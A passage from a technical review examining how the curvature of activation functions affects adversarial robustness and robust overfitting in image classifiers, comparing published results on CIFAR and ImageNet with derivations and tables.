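| LiSHT | $\tanh x$ | 1 | 2 |
| GELU | $\Phi(x)$ | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| SiLU | $s(x)$ | 0.25 | 0.5 |

A fourth function, Mish, is $x\tanh(\ln(1+e^x))$. Its second derivative peaks at about 0.64, slightly to the left of zero. ReLU has no second derivative at its corner, so this definition doesn't give it a curvature.

### From the activation to the smallest fooling perturbation

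Why should the second derivative matter for robustness? Take a network with one hidden layer and a single output, where $w_j$ is the vector of weights into hidden unit $j$ and $v_j$ is the unit's outgoing weight. Differentiating the output twice with respect to the image $x$ gives

$$f(x)=\sum_j v_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x),\qquad \nabla f(x)=\sum_j v_j\,\sigma'(w_j\cdot x)\,w_j,\qquad \nabla^2 f(x)=\sum_j v_j\,\sigma''(w_j\cdot x)\,w_jw_j^{\top}.$$

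The last expression is the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixels. Its largest eigenvalue, $\nu$, is the output's second derivative in the direction where the output curves upward most. If $|\sigma''|$ never exceeds $\kappa$, then $\nu$ is at most $\kappa\sum_j|v_j|\,\|w_j\|^2$. For fixed weights, a less curved activation therefore lowers this bound on the output's curvature.

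The link from $\nu$ to robustness comes from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*. Suppose that a negative output means class 1, a positive output means class 0, and the output for some image in class 1 is $-c$. An attacker has to raise it by $c$. Assume also that the output is a quadratic function near the image, with gradient $g$. A perturbation of length $r$ then raises the output by at most $\|g\|r+\tfrac12\nu r^2$, and setting this equal to $c$ gives the shortest length that could possibly work. Moving along $u$, the direction of greatest curvature, gives a length that certainly works. If $R(a)$ stands for the length $r$ at which $ar+\tfrac12\nu r^2$ reaches $c$, the smallest fooling perturbation $\delta^*$ lies between two of its values:

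$$R(a)=\frac{\sqrt{a^2+2\nu c}-a}{\nu},\qquad R(\|g\|)\le\|\delta^*\|\le R(|g\cdot u|)$$

With $\|g\|=1$ and $c=1$, the lower bound is close to 1 when $\nu$ is close to zero, 0.73 when $\nu=1$ and 0.5 when $\nu=4$. The bound applies to the Euclidean length of the perturbation, whereas the experiments limit the change to each pixel.

The two bounds coincide when the gradient points along $u$. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the gradient and $u$ on CIFAR-10. It averaged 0.43 for an ordinary network and 0.90 after fine-tuning on adversarial examples, so the bounds are fairly tight for robust networks. They also trained networks by penalizing the curvature of the loss instead of using adversarial examples. A ResNet-18 trained this way had 36.3% robust accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 0.0% for normal training and 43.7% for adversarial training. This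 is good evidence that a less curved loss makes a network more robust.

The step from the loss back to the activation is weaker. Singla and colleagues offer their analysis as intuition and say they do not rigorously prove a monotonic relationship between activation curvature and robustness. The bound holds the gradient and the output fixed, but a network trained with another activation will differ in both. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also point out that a ReLU network's output is piecewise linear, so the Hessian of its output scores is exactly zero away from the corners. Read literally, the bound would therefore make ReLU the ideal activation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues avoided the zero Hessian in their own measurements by comparing gradients a finite distance apart.

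*Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) derives a curvature bound for networks with many layers, in which each layer contributes its own curvature multiplied by the slopes of the layers that feed it. Large weights can therefore give a network high curvature even when its activation has little. Srinivas and colleagues measure curvature by dividing the Hessian's norm by the gradient's instead of using the raw Hessian, because doubling a network's output doubles the Hessian without making the function any less linear.

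Singla and colleagues tested the link in adversarially trained ResNet-18s and found that the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian was higher for activations with higher curvature. They did not divide the eigenvalue by the size of the gradient, so part of the difference could come from the networks being steeper rather than more curved.

### Robust overfitting

Singla and colleagues' main evidence concerns overfitting. In ordinary training, practitioners usually train for as long as they can, because accuracy on test images seldom suffers. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) showed that long adversarial training can make a network less robust on test images. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while robustness on the training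 images kept improving. This pattern, called robust overfitting, appeared on four datasets. On ImageNet, continuing to train a published robust network lowered its robust accuracy from 37.3% to 14.5%.

Neither smoother learning-rate schedules nor the standard remedies prevented the decline. With a ResNet-18, early stopping based on 1,000 held-out images gave 53.1% robust accuracy. Training to the end gave 44.8% with the best weight decay, 51.2% with cutout (which masks a random patch of each image) and 50.9% with mixup (which trains on blends of two images). Only early stopping combined with extra unlabelled images did clearly better, at 59.8%. Rice and colleagues also found that plain PGD training with early stopping matched TRADES, a more elaborate method that researchers had regarded as a substantial advance.

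Clean accuracy often keeps rising after robust accuracy has peaked, so stopping early can sacrifice some clean accuracy. An activation that prevented the decline in robust accuracy would let the experimenter train to the end and keep the gains in both.

### Five activations on ResNet-18

Singla and colleagues used the training settings of Rice and colleagues and changed only the activation. They trained each ResNet-18 for 200 epochs with PGD-10 at a limit of 8/255, held out a tenth of the training images to choose the best checkpoint, and tested with PGD-20 from five random starts. The gap in the table is the robust generalization gap, which is robust accuracy on the training images minus robust accuracy on the test images, both measured at the end of training.

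| CIFAR-10 | Curvature | Robust, training | Robust, test | Gap | Robust, test (best checkpoint) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 2 | 92.27% | 47.21% | 45.06 | 50.31% |
| ReLU | undefined | 82.46% | 49.25% | 33.21 | 51.06% |
| GELU | 0.80 | 65.45% | 49.31% | 16.14 | 50.15% |
| Mish | 0.64 | 57.00% | 49.18% | 7.82 | 49.62% |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 56.15% | 48.91% | 7.24 | 49.41% |

Among the smooth functions, the gap shrinks as the curvature falls. The drop in accuracy from the best checkpoint to the last also shrinks, from 3.1 points for LiSHT to 0.5 for SiLU. The difference between training and test accuracy on clean images follows the same order, and is 15.2 points for ReLU and 5.2 for SiLU. This suggests that low curvature limits fitting in general, not just fitting to adversarial examples.

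With early stopping (last column), however, ReLU is the most robust of the five and SiLU the least, 1.65 points behind. Each figure has a sampling error of about half a point on 10,000 test images, so the order of closely ranked entries means little, but nothing here suggests that low curvature raises the best robustness a network can reach on CIFAR-10.

Results on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of images spread over 100 classes, make a better case.

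| CIFAR-100 | Robust, training | Robust, test | Gap | Robust, test (best checkpoint) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 93.58% | 18.62% | 74.96 | 22.48% |
| ReLU | 79.87% | 18.81% | 61.06 | 25.91% |
| GELU | 57.96% | 21.56% | 36.40 | 26.33% |
| Mish | 39.65% | 24.27% | 15.38 | 25.88% |
| SiLU | 37.81% | 24.29% | 13.52 | 25.82% |

In this experiment, ReLU loses 7.1 points of robust accuracy between its best checkpoint and its last, while SiLU loses 1.5 and finishes 5.5 points ahead. With early stopping, the two are equally robust. SiLU's final clean accuracy is also higher, 52.65% against 51.58%. Low curvature therefore gives about the same result as early stopping, without the need to choose when to stop.

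All these figures come from PGD, so functions within a point or two of each other might rank differently under a stronger attack such as AutoAttack. But AutoAttack is very unlikely to eliminate differences of 25 points or more in the gap.

### One function with adjustable curvature

The five activations differ in many ways besides curvature. Parametric Swish, $x\,s(\beta x)$, has a curvature of $\beta/2$, as Yu and colleagues also derive, so changing $\beta$ adjusts the curvature within one family. Singla and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with five values of $\beta$ and reported results for the final checkpoints.

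| β | Curvature | Robust, training | Robust, test | Gap | Clean, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 47.00% | 45.24% | 1.76 | 73.57% |
| 1 (SiLU) | 0.5 | 56.15% | 48.91% | 7.24 | 80.55% |
| 2 | 1 | 69.65% | 49.60% | 20.05 | 83.39% |
| 4 | 2 | 83.00% | 49.92% | 33.08 | 84.48% |
| 10 | 5 | 89.20% | 50.63% | 38.57 | 83.57% |

The gap grows steadily with $\beta$, from under 2 points to almost 39. GELU fits this trend. It is close to $x\,s(1.702x)$, and linear interpolation between $\beta=1$ and $\beta=2$ predicts a gap of about 16 points at $\beta=1.702$, which matches GELU's gap.

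But robustness on test images rises with the gap. The network with the most curved activation has the largest gap and is the most robust in the table, while the one with the smallest gap is the least robust and has by far the lowest clean accuracy. With early stopping, $\beta=10$ beat ReLU by 0.33 points of robust accuracy and 1.24 points of clean accuracy. Yu and colleagues later placed the optimum at a peak second derivative of 4 to 10.

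The gap also cannot always widen with curvature. Parametric Swish approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows, but its gap at $\beta=10$ is five points wider than ReLU's. The gap must therefore narrow at some larger $\beta$, even though curvature keeps increasing without limit.

### LeakyReLU and the same pattern with a corner

To test whether smoothness was necessary, Singla and colleagues varied $k$, the slope of LeakyReLU for negative inputs. LeakyReLU has no second derivative at zero, so they instead used the difference between its two slopes, $|1-k|$, which they call approximate curvature.

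| k | Approximate curvature | Robust, training | Robust, test | Gap | Clean, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 52.74% | 48.71% | 4.03 | 79.56% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 63.06% | 49.62% | 13.44 | 83.56% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 69.64% | 49.34% | 20.30 | 84.21% |
| 0 (ReLU) | 1 | 82.46% | 49.47% | 32.99 | 83.73% |
| −0.2 | 1.2 | 85.89% | 48.16% | 37.73 | 83.01% |

A LeakyReLU with $k=0.5$ has a smaller robust overfitting gap than SiLU despite its corner, so an activation can reduce robust overfitting without being smooth. With $k=0.3$, the network had almost the same robustness and clean accuracy as with ReLU, and its gap was nearly 20 points smaller.

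The experiment refutes the claim that a continuous derivative is necessary, but it does not show that the corner is harmless. Approximate curvature is the height of the jump in the derivative, which Xie and colleagues blame, so raising $k$ lowers the approximate curvature and shrinks the jump by the same amount. The experiment therefore does not rule out that jumps do harm in proportion to their size.

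Approximate curvature, $|1-k|$, also measures the total change in slope, whereas the second-derivative measure used for smooth functions gives the fastest rate at which the slope changes. The slopes of softplus, SiLU and ReLU all go from 0 far to the left to 1 far to the right, so a measure based on the total change would give all three the same value. The paper has no single scale that covers both tables.

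### Network width

Singla and colleagues found a related effect when they varied network size. In ordinary training, test error often falls as a network grows, then rises, then falls again once the network is large enough to fit all its training data. This pattern is called double descent. Rice and colleagues had observed it in adversarial training with ReLU when they widened a Wide ResNet, a residual network with extra channels in each layer. Training for longer, however, hurt robustness at every width.

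When Singla and colleagues repeated the experiment, ReLU again showed double descent, but with SiLU the robust test error fell steadily as the network got wider. A SiLU network with a width factor of 4 matched a ReLU network with a width factor of 15, using much less computation. At the greatest widths the two activations performed equally well, and Singla and colleagues concede that low-curvature activations may not be useful for very wide networks. Their curves average the error over the last three epochs of training, after robust overfitting has increased it. Rice and colleagues found that with early stopping, the error of ReLU networks kept falling as width increased, so part of SiLU's advantage at moderate widths would probably disappear if both networks were compared at their best checkpoints.

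### How much of the smaller gap is lower training accuracy

The gap between robust accuracy on the training images and on the test images can narrow because training accuracy falls or because test accuracy rises. On CIFAR-10, moving from ReLU to SiLU narrows the gap by 26.0 points. Robust accuracy falls by 26.3 points on the training images and by 0.3 on the test images, so the whole reduction comes from fitting the training images less well. On CIFAR-100, the gap narrows by 47.5 points, of which 42.1 come from lower training accuracy and 5.5, or about 12%, from better test accuracy.

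Lower training accuracy is not an objection in itself, since every regularizer works by stopping a network from fitting its training data too closely. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, found across many methods that robust overfitting was generally lower when the robust loss on the training images was higher. The restraint is justified if it improves results on test images. On CIFAR-100 it did, at least for networks trained to the end. On CIFAR-10 it made the late stages of training slightly more stable but lowered SiLU's clean accuracy to 80.55%, against ReLU's 83.73%. At $\beta=0.5$ the network underfitted the training data.

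In the extreme case, LeakyReLU is the identity at $k=1$, and parametric Swish is $x/2$ at $\beta=0$. A network built from either would be linear apart from its few other nonlinear parts. It would hardly overfit, but it would be a poor classifier, so a small generalization gap is a good sign only if test robustness does not fall.

Stutz and colleagues cited the claim about low curvature and also tested SiLU, Mish and GELU directly, but did not find the effect. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs with PGD-7 and evaluated it with AutoAttack on 1,000 images. Their results for ReLU and SiLU, converted from error rates, are below.

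| Stutz and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Robust, training | Robust, test | Gap | Robust, test (best checkpoint) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 89.3% | 37.2% | 52.1 | 45.4% |
| SiLU | 94.4% | 40.0% | 54.4 | 46.3% |

SiLU's gap is slightly larger than ReLU's, and its network fits the training images better. The differences in test robustness are small for a sample of 1,000 images, where the standard error is about 1.5 points. But SiLU's robust accuracy on training images was 56% in one laboratory and 94% in the other, against the stronger attack. The low training accuracy that Singla and colleagues observed therefore cannot be a fixed property of SiLU. The two set-ups differ in several respects, including the learning-rate schedule and the number of attack steps, and nobody has isolated the cause.

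Some algebra suggests why it might depend on the settings. Parametric Swish is a rescaled SiLU:

$$x\,s(\beta x)=\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{SiLU}(\beta x)$$

A SiLU network can therefore compute exactly what a network with $\beta=10$ computes, by making the weights and bias into each unit ten times larger and the weights out of it ten times smaller. The activation's curvature determines only how large the weights must be to produce a given curvature in the network, not how much curvature the network can have. Weight decay, the learning rate and the length of training all influence whether the weights grow that large. If this is right, $\beta$ behaves much like another training setting, and comparing activation functions under the same training recipe partly measures how well the recipe's scale suits each function.

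### What the peak second derivative leaves out

Singla and colleagues rely on LiSHT for their claim that a smooth function can do worse than ReLU. LiSHT is smooth, and on CIFAR-10 its final robust accuracy was two points lower than ReLU's. But it is not a smoothed ReLU. It is symmetric about zero, so it returns the same positive value for −3 and 3, and away from zero it closely follows the absolute value $|x|$. It is also a near relative of one of the parametric Swish functions:

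$$\mathrm{LiSHT}(x)=2\cdot x\,s(2x)-x$$

LiSHT is twice the Swish function with $\beta=2$, minus $x$. Subtracting $x$ doesn't change the second derivative, so LiSHT's second derivative is twice that of Swish at every input, and the next layer's weights can undo the doubling. Yet LiSHT had a gap of 45 points and Swish had a gap of 20. Swish with $\beta=4$ has the same curvature as LiSHT, 2, without any rescaling, and their gaps still differ by 12 points.

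What LiSHT lacks is a linear part. Swish at $\beta=2$ is half the identity plus half LiSHT, and the identity carries the sign of the input forward. LeakyReLU splits in a similar way:

$$\mathrm{LeakyReLU}(x)=\tfrac{1+k}{2}\,x+\tfrac{1-k}{2}\,|x|$$

The ratio of the second coefficient to the first rises from one third at $k=0.5$ to 1 for ReLU and 1.5 at $k=-0.2$, and the gap rises with it. A plausible reading of all these tables is that overfitting increases as an activation's nonlinear part grows relative to its linear part, over the range of inputs that the units receive. Peak curvature tracks this relative size well within one family of functions but poorly between families. The ratio of curvature to slope, which Srinivas and colleagues favour, comes closer to it.

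### Results that separate the two accounts

Neither Singla et al. nor Xie et al. designed an experiment to decide between their explanations, so the comparison below is an inference from results they gathered for other purposes.

Some results could be explained by either smoothness or low curvature. These include the LeakyReLU series and ELU's loss of robustness as its corner grew, because in each case the jump in slope and the curvature increase together.

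SmoothReLU is harder to reconcile with the low-curvature account. Its second derivative starts at 400, 800 times that of SiLU, yet on ImageNet it beat both ReLU and the far less curved softplus. If low curvature determined the result, softplus should have won. The total change in slope doesn't explain the result either, since it is 1 for SmoothReLU, softplus and ReLU. This evidence is limited because training adjusts $\alpha$ separately in each layer, and Xie and colleagues do not report the final values.

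Replacing ReLU's derivative in the backward pass alone gained 3.9 points, and this result does not have this weakness because the activation's curvature did not change. Better gradients can explain the gain directly, but the Hessian of the network's function cannot. However, the substitute derivative may have led training to weights that give a less curved network.

The training loss supports the same conclusion. When Xie and colleagues used the softplus derivative only for the weight updates, robustness rose and the loss on the training images fell from 2.71 to 2.59, whereas a regularizer would normally be expected to raise it. When they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD-1, SiLU had 4.1 points more training error than ReLU, which is closer to what Singla and colleagues found. The poorer fit brought no benefit, as SiLU was also significantly less robust than ReLU under AutoAttack. Softplus,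 by contrast, improved on ReLU by 2.3 points.

The two accounts may therefore describe different situations. A ResNet-18 with ReLU can fit more than 80% of attacked CIFAR-10 training images, so an activation can help by limiting how closely the network fits these images. A ResNet-50 trained for 100 epochs on ImageNet is still far from fitting its training data, so an activation helps there if it makes the training loss easier to reduce.

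## Activation functions with adjustable curvature

If the best amount of curvature depends on the network and on how it is trained, a fixed function such as SiLU or GELU will often have too much or too little. Several groups have therefore built activations with a parameter that sets the curvature, which they either train along with the weights or choose by trying many values. On CIFAR-10, these functions do best when much more sharply curved than SiLU, which seems at first to contradict the low-curvature view. In the formulas below, α sets the sharpness of every function, so parametric Swish is written $x\,s(\alpha x)$, whose second derivative peaks at α/2.

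### PSSiLU

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness*, began with networks that had only ordinary training. They took six functions with one adjustable parameter each, trained networks at several fixed values of it, and used weak attacks, since strong ones defeat any such network. Two properties helped: positive outputs for negative inputs, and a higher curvature than SiLU's, up to a point. They combined the two in the parametric shifted SiLU, or PSSiLU:

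$$\mathrm{PSSiLU}(x)=\frac{x\,\big(s(\alpha x)-\beta\big)}{1-\beta},\qquad \alpha>0,\quad 0\le\beta<1$$

At β = 0, this is parametric Swish. For large positive inputs, the function stays close to $x$ for any β. For large negative inputs, its slope approaches $-\beta/(1-\beta)$, so with β = 0.3 an input of −10 gives about +4.3. The parameter α controls how sharply the function bends near zero, though β also has some effect. The second derivative at zero is $\alpha/(2(1-\beta))$, so raising β from 0 to 0.3 increases it by 43%.

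In adversarial training, the optimizer learns α and β along with the weights. All layers share the same two values, so PSSiLU adds only two parameters to the network. Training starts from plain SiLU, and a penalty of 10|β| in the loss keeps the slope on the negative side small.

Dai and colleagues trained with PGD-10 and tested with AutoAttack at a perturbation limit of 0.031 (almost exactly 8/255). They trained ResNet-18 and the larger WideResNet-28-10, each with and without six million extra images from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10.

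| Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18, extra images | WideResNet | WideResNet, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 44.58% | 53.67% | 45.98% | 59.27% |
| SiLU | 46.78% | 54.07% | 47.51% | 55.10% |
| Parametric Swish, α learned | 45.45% | 55.20% | 47.03% | 60.37% |
| PSSiLU, α and β learned | 44.70% | 58.21% | 48.26% | 61.96% |

Without the extra images, PSSiLU ties with ReLU on ResNet-18 and leads by 2.28 points on the WideResNet. With them, it leads by 4.54 points on ResNet-18 and 2.69 points on the WideResNet.

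The optimizer adjusts α to fit the training images more closely. Across 11 models, this moved parametric Swish and softplus towards the shape of ReLU, and so towards higher curvature. When the models trained only on CIFAR-10's own training images, the closer fit did not carry over to the test set, and learning α gave worse results than fixing it at 1. With six million more images, overfitting was less of a risk, and SiLU's low curvature became a disadvantage, leaving it 4.17 points behind ReLU on the WideResNet. These results are consistent with low curvature acting as a regularizer.

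β's contribution is harder to judge. In the trained networks, β settled at zero, which reduced PSSiLU to parametric Swish. Yet with the extra images, PSSiLU beat parametric Swish by 3.01 points on ResNet-18 and 1.59 on the WideResNet. Dai and colleagues suggest that β helps the optimizer reach a better minimum. But β also started at zero, under a strong penalty, so the two set-ups may have hardly differed during training. Each figure comes from a single random seed, so differences between runs could account for part of the gap. Fixing β at 0.3 on ResNet-18 gave 56.8% with the extra images and 42.7% without, so a positive β can work well when data is plentiful.

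The source of the extra data also matters. With 500,000 real photographs instead of the generated images, the WideResNet with PSSiLU scored 53.8%, below ReLU's 55.5% and parametric Swish's 56.1%.

Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, tested PSSiLU independently by training ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a single-step attack. Under PGD-10, ReLU scored 30.59%, PSSiLU 32.22%, parametric Swish 33.76% and plain SiLU 34.07%. Repeated runs of the ReLU network had a standard deviation of only 0.15 points, so it is unlikely that PSSiLU scored lower than SiLU by chance. Peng and colleagues recommended smooth functions without learned parameters.

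### RCR-AF and its complexity argument

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RCR-AF*, proposed a function that they describe as combining GELU's smoothness with ReLU's monotonicity. Its formula looks new, but a line of algebra turns it into softplus:

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln(1+e^{-\alpha x})+x=\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\big(e^{\alpha x}(1+e^{-\alpha x})\big)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln(1+e^{\alpha x})$$

RCR-AF is softplus with its input first clipped to the range from −γ/α to γ/α, where γ is a second parameter. The output therefore cannot exceed about γ/α, and inputs outside the range receive no gradient.

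The argument for this design uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can match random labels. For a class $F$ and $n$ training inputs $x_i$, it is

$$R_S(F)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\sup_{f\in F}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i f(x_i)\Big],$$

where each $\xi_i$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A class that can fit such noise offers a weaker guarantee that good training results will carry over to new data. For a network with many layers, a known bound is

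$$R_S(F)\le\frac{c}{\sqrt{n}}\Big(\prod_i k_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i (b_i/k_i)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}.$$

Here $c$ limits the length of the inputs, $k_i$ limits how much the weights of layer $i$ can stretch their input, and $b_i$ limits another norm of the same weights. Yu, Wang and colleagues replace $k_i$ and $b_i$ with smaller values, because clipping limits how large a layer's output can be. With γ fixed, raising α lowers both this limit and the bound.

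This reasoning has a gap, because the product of the $k_i$ has to control how fast the output changes with the input, and clipping limits only the output's size. Within the permitted range, a small change in the input can still pass through at the full rate. The bound also concerns ordinary test images, not adversarial ones. It keeps falling as α grows, but in their experiments with ordinary training, accuracy declined once α exceeded 50. They attribute this to underfitting, which a bound on the generalization gap cannot predict.

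The experiments varied α while keeping γ near 66.7. Raising α from 5 to 50 therefore increased the peak second derivative from 1.25 to 12.5 but also lowered the ceiling from 13.3 to 1.3, so the results cannot separate the two effects. The best ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 used α = 36 and reached 51.96% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 49.82% for ReLU and 49.36% for GELU. The text gives 47.45% for Swish and a figure caption gives 49.36%, but the stated margin of 4.51 points over Swish matches the lower number.

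At α = 36, the peak second derivative is 9 and the ceiling is 1.85. If a unit's inputs had a standard deviation of 1, about 3% of them would exceed that ceiling. RCR-AF's 2.14-point lead over ReLU is the gap between its best result in a sweep of α values, each run once, and the best of three ReLU runs. This selection favours RCR-AF, though probably not by enough to explain the whole lead.

### A family with a known peak

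The March 2026 study by Yu and colleagues drops the complexity argument and concentrates on the peak second derivative. It uses a family of functions that starts from softplus. To get the next member, differentiate the current one and multiply by $x$:

$$\sigma_0(x)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln(1+e^{\alpha x}),\qquad \sigma_1(x)=x\,\sigma_0'(x)=x\,s(\alpha x),\qquad \sigma_2(x)=x\,\sigma_1'(x)$$

The second member is parametric Swish. Differentiating $x\,\sigma_n'(x)$ twice gives

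$$\sigma_{n+1}''(x)=2\,\sigma_n''(x)+x\,\sigma_n'''(x).$$

At zero the last term vanishes, so each step doubles the second derivative there. Its value is α/4 for softplus, α/2 for parametric Swish and α for the third function. Each of these is also the maximum of that function's second derivative.

With this family, functions of different shapes can have the same peak second derivative. Yu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with all three functions and every whole number α from 1 to 50. They used DAJAT, a form of adversarial training with stronger data augmentation, and tested with AutoAttack. The three curves of robust accuracy differed markedly when plotted against α, but when plotted against the peak second derivative they nearly coincided up to a value of about 15. Robustness rose until the peak reached about 4, was highest between 4 and 10, and then declined.

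Three differently shaped functions follow the same curve, which is better evidence that curvature matters than a comparison of SiLU with GELU. However, the three functions are closely related, and all approach ReLU as α grows. Softplus also provides little evidence about the decline, because its peak curvature is only 12.5 at α = 50.

The same range also performed best with two other training methods (TRADES and DKL), with WideResNet-28-10, and on CIFAR-100. Most of these tests used only parametric Swish.

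### Tuned functions against the usual ones

Yu and colleagues also compared the three functions, each with a peak of 7, with common activations under the same DAJAT training.

| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Peak second derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 85.23% | 51.37% | ∞ |
| LeakyReLU, slope 0.01 | 84.52% | 51.24% | ∞ |
| ELU | 78.39% | 43.11% | 1.0 |
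| GELU | 84.88% | 51.69% | 0.80 |
| Swish (SiLU) | 82.53% | 48.08% | 0.5 |
| Mish | 82.63% | 48.75% | 0.64 (0.362 in the paper) |
| Softplus, α = 28 | 86.65% | 54.57% | 7 |
| Parametric Swish, α = 14 | 87.24% | 54.79% | 7 |
| Third function, α = 7 | 86.08% | 54.49% | 7 |

The best tuned function beats ReLU by 3.42 points of robust accuracy and 2.01 points of clean accuracy. ReLU beats the smooth functions SiLU, Mish and ELU, so smoothness alone does not produce this advantage. The best-performing functions are close to ReLU. The slope of softplus at α = 28 rises from 0.1 to 0.9 between inputs of −0.08 and +0.08. If inputs had a standard deviation of 1, only about 6% of them would fall in that range.

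The value of 0.362 for Mish is wrong. Mish is $x\,g(x)$ with $g(x)=\tanh(\ln(1+e^x))$, so its second derivative at zero is $2g'(0)$. Since $\tanh(\ln 2)=0.6$,

$$2g'(0)=2\times(1-0.6^2)\times\tfrac12=0.64.$$

Singla and colleagues likewise rank Mish's curvature between those of GELU and SiLU. The correction supports Yu and colleagues' argument, because robustness now rises with curvature from SiLU through Mish to GELU. ELU is still an exception, since its peak second derivative is higher than GELU's but it is 8.58 points less robust. The peak therefore predicts robustness poorly outside families of similarly shaped functions.

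Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they ran training only once for each setting. This is a bigger problem for the exact limits of 4 and 10 than for the general pattern, because neighbouring values of α act as rough repeats of one another. The three separate runs at a peak of 7 also differ by only 0.3 points. A lead of more than three points is too large to be explained by sampling error on 10,000 test images. But Yu and colleagues searched over α for the new functions and left the others at their defaults. GELU can be sharpened in the same way by using $\mathrm{GELU}(tx)/t$, which multiplies its curvature by $t$.

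The extra training time and memory depend on the function. In 20 epochs of ordinary training, ReLU took 5.88 minutes and 0.73 GB of memory, parametric Swish 6.93 minutes and 1.25 GB, and the third function 8.86 minutes and 2.30 GB. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend the first two members of the family.

### Curvature with respect to the weights

Yu and colleagues' explanation concerns the Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights, which contains the second derivatives, whereas Singla and colleagues studied the Hessian with respect to the pixels. Large entries in the weight Hessian mean that the loss changes sharply when the weights move, and a common hypothesis is that networks in flatter regions generalize better.

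For a network with one hidden layer, let $w_{ij}$ be the weight from input $x_j$ to hidden unit $i$, and $v_i$ the unit's outgoing weight:

$$z_i=\sum_j w_{ij}x_j+b_i,\qquad f=\sum_i v_i\,\sigma(z_i)+b,\qquad L=\tfrac12(f-y)^2$$

Differentiating the output twice with respect to one hidden weight gives

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_{ij}}=v_i\,\sigma'(z_i)\,x_j,\qquad \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial w_{ij}^2}=v_i\,\sigma''(z_i)\,x_j^2.$$

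The corresponding diagonal entry of the loss Hessian is then

$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w_{ij}^2}=\big(v_i\,\sigma'(z_i)\,x_j\big)^2+(f-y)\,v_i\,\sigma''(z_i)\,x_j^2.$$

The first term is never negative and does not depend on $\sigma''$. The second term can have either sign and is proportional to $\sigma''$ and to the prediction error $f-y$, which stays large for much of adversarial training. For the outgoing weights, the diagonal entry is $\sigma(z_i)^2$, which does not depend on $\sigma''$.

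Yu and colleagues extend the formula to deeper networks, but one step leaves out interactions between units in the same layer, so the extended formula is exact only for networks with up to two hidden layers. The omission changes the size of the terms, but the formula is still linear in the second derivatives.

To test the explanation, they measured the root mean square of the diagonal entries in trained ResNet-18s. It was lowest when the activation's peak was between 4 and 10, the same range where robustness was best, and rose on both sides. But these networks had ordinary training, so the measurement does not show that the flatter networks were the robust ones. The formula also explains only the rise above 10. With the weights and errors held fixed, a smaller $\sigma''$ shrinks the second term, so the rise below 4 must come from changes in the weights, the slopes or the errors.

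### Better test results with a wider gap

The results of Singla and colleagues and those of Yu and colleagues agree more closely than their conclusions do. In Singla and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, the parametric Swish function with the widest gap also had the best final test robustness. Its peak second derivative was 5, which is within the range of 4 to 10 that Yu and colleagues later reported.

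The gap widened because robust accuracy rose faster on training images than on test images. Singla and colleagues focused on the gap and the decline late in training, which low curvature reduces. Yu and colleagues ranked functions by test robustness, which is better on CIFAR-10 with higher curvature.

The CIFAR-100 results are harder to reconcile. Singla and colleagues found that SiLU did much better than more curved functions when training ran to the end, whereas Yu and colleagues again found the optimum between 4 and 10. DAJAT's stronger augmentation may already limit overfitting, so that a low-curvature activation helps less. Consistent with this explanation, Dai and colleagues found large gains from more curved functions when they added generated images.

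### How the surrounding weights absorb α

The derivation that follows does not come from any of the papers cited here, although it uses a scaling argument that is well known in other settings. Softplus can be rescaled in the same way as parametric Swish: with sharpness α it is $\sigma_\alpha(x)=\psi(\alpha x)/\alpha$, where $\psi(x)=\ln(1+e^x)$ is the ordinary softplus. For a hidden unit with incoming weight $w$, bias $b$ and outgoing weight $v$,

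$$v\,\sigma_\alpha(wx+b)=\frac{v}{\alpha}\,\psi(\alpha w x+\alpha b).$$

For example, a unit with α = 10, $w=0.5$, $b=-0.1$ and $v=2$ computes the same function as an ordinary softplus unit with input weight 5, bias −1 and output weight 0.2.

In a deeper network, multiplying every hidden output by α gives

$$\alpha h_\ell=\psi\big(W_\ell\,(\alpha h_{\ell-1})+\alpha b_\ell\big).$$

A softplus network with parameter α can be converted to one with α = 1 by multiplying the first layer's weights and all hidden biases by α and dividing the final layer's weights by α. The other weights stay the same. Softplus networks of a given size can therefore represent exactly the same functions for every positive, finite α. The same holds within each of the other two families in the study by Yu and colleagues, because all three have the form $\psi(\alpha x)/\alpha$, each with a different $\psi$. Two networks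 that compute the same function also have the same pixel gradients and the same adversarial examples.

What α does change is training. Take stochastic gradient descent with learning rate $r$ and weight decay $\lambda$, and let $u=\alpha w$ be the matching weight in the ordinary softplus network. Since $\partial L/\partial w=\alpha\,\partial L/\partial u$, the update for $w$ becomes

$$u\leftarrow u-\alpha^2 r\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial u}+\frac{\lambda}{\alpha^2}\,u\right).$$

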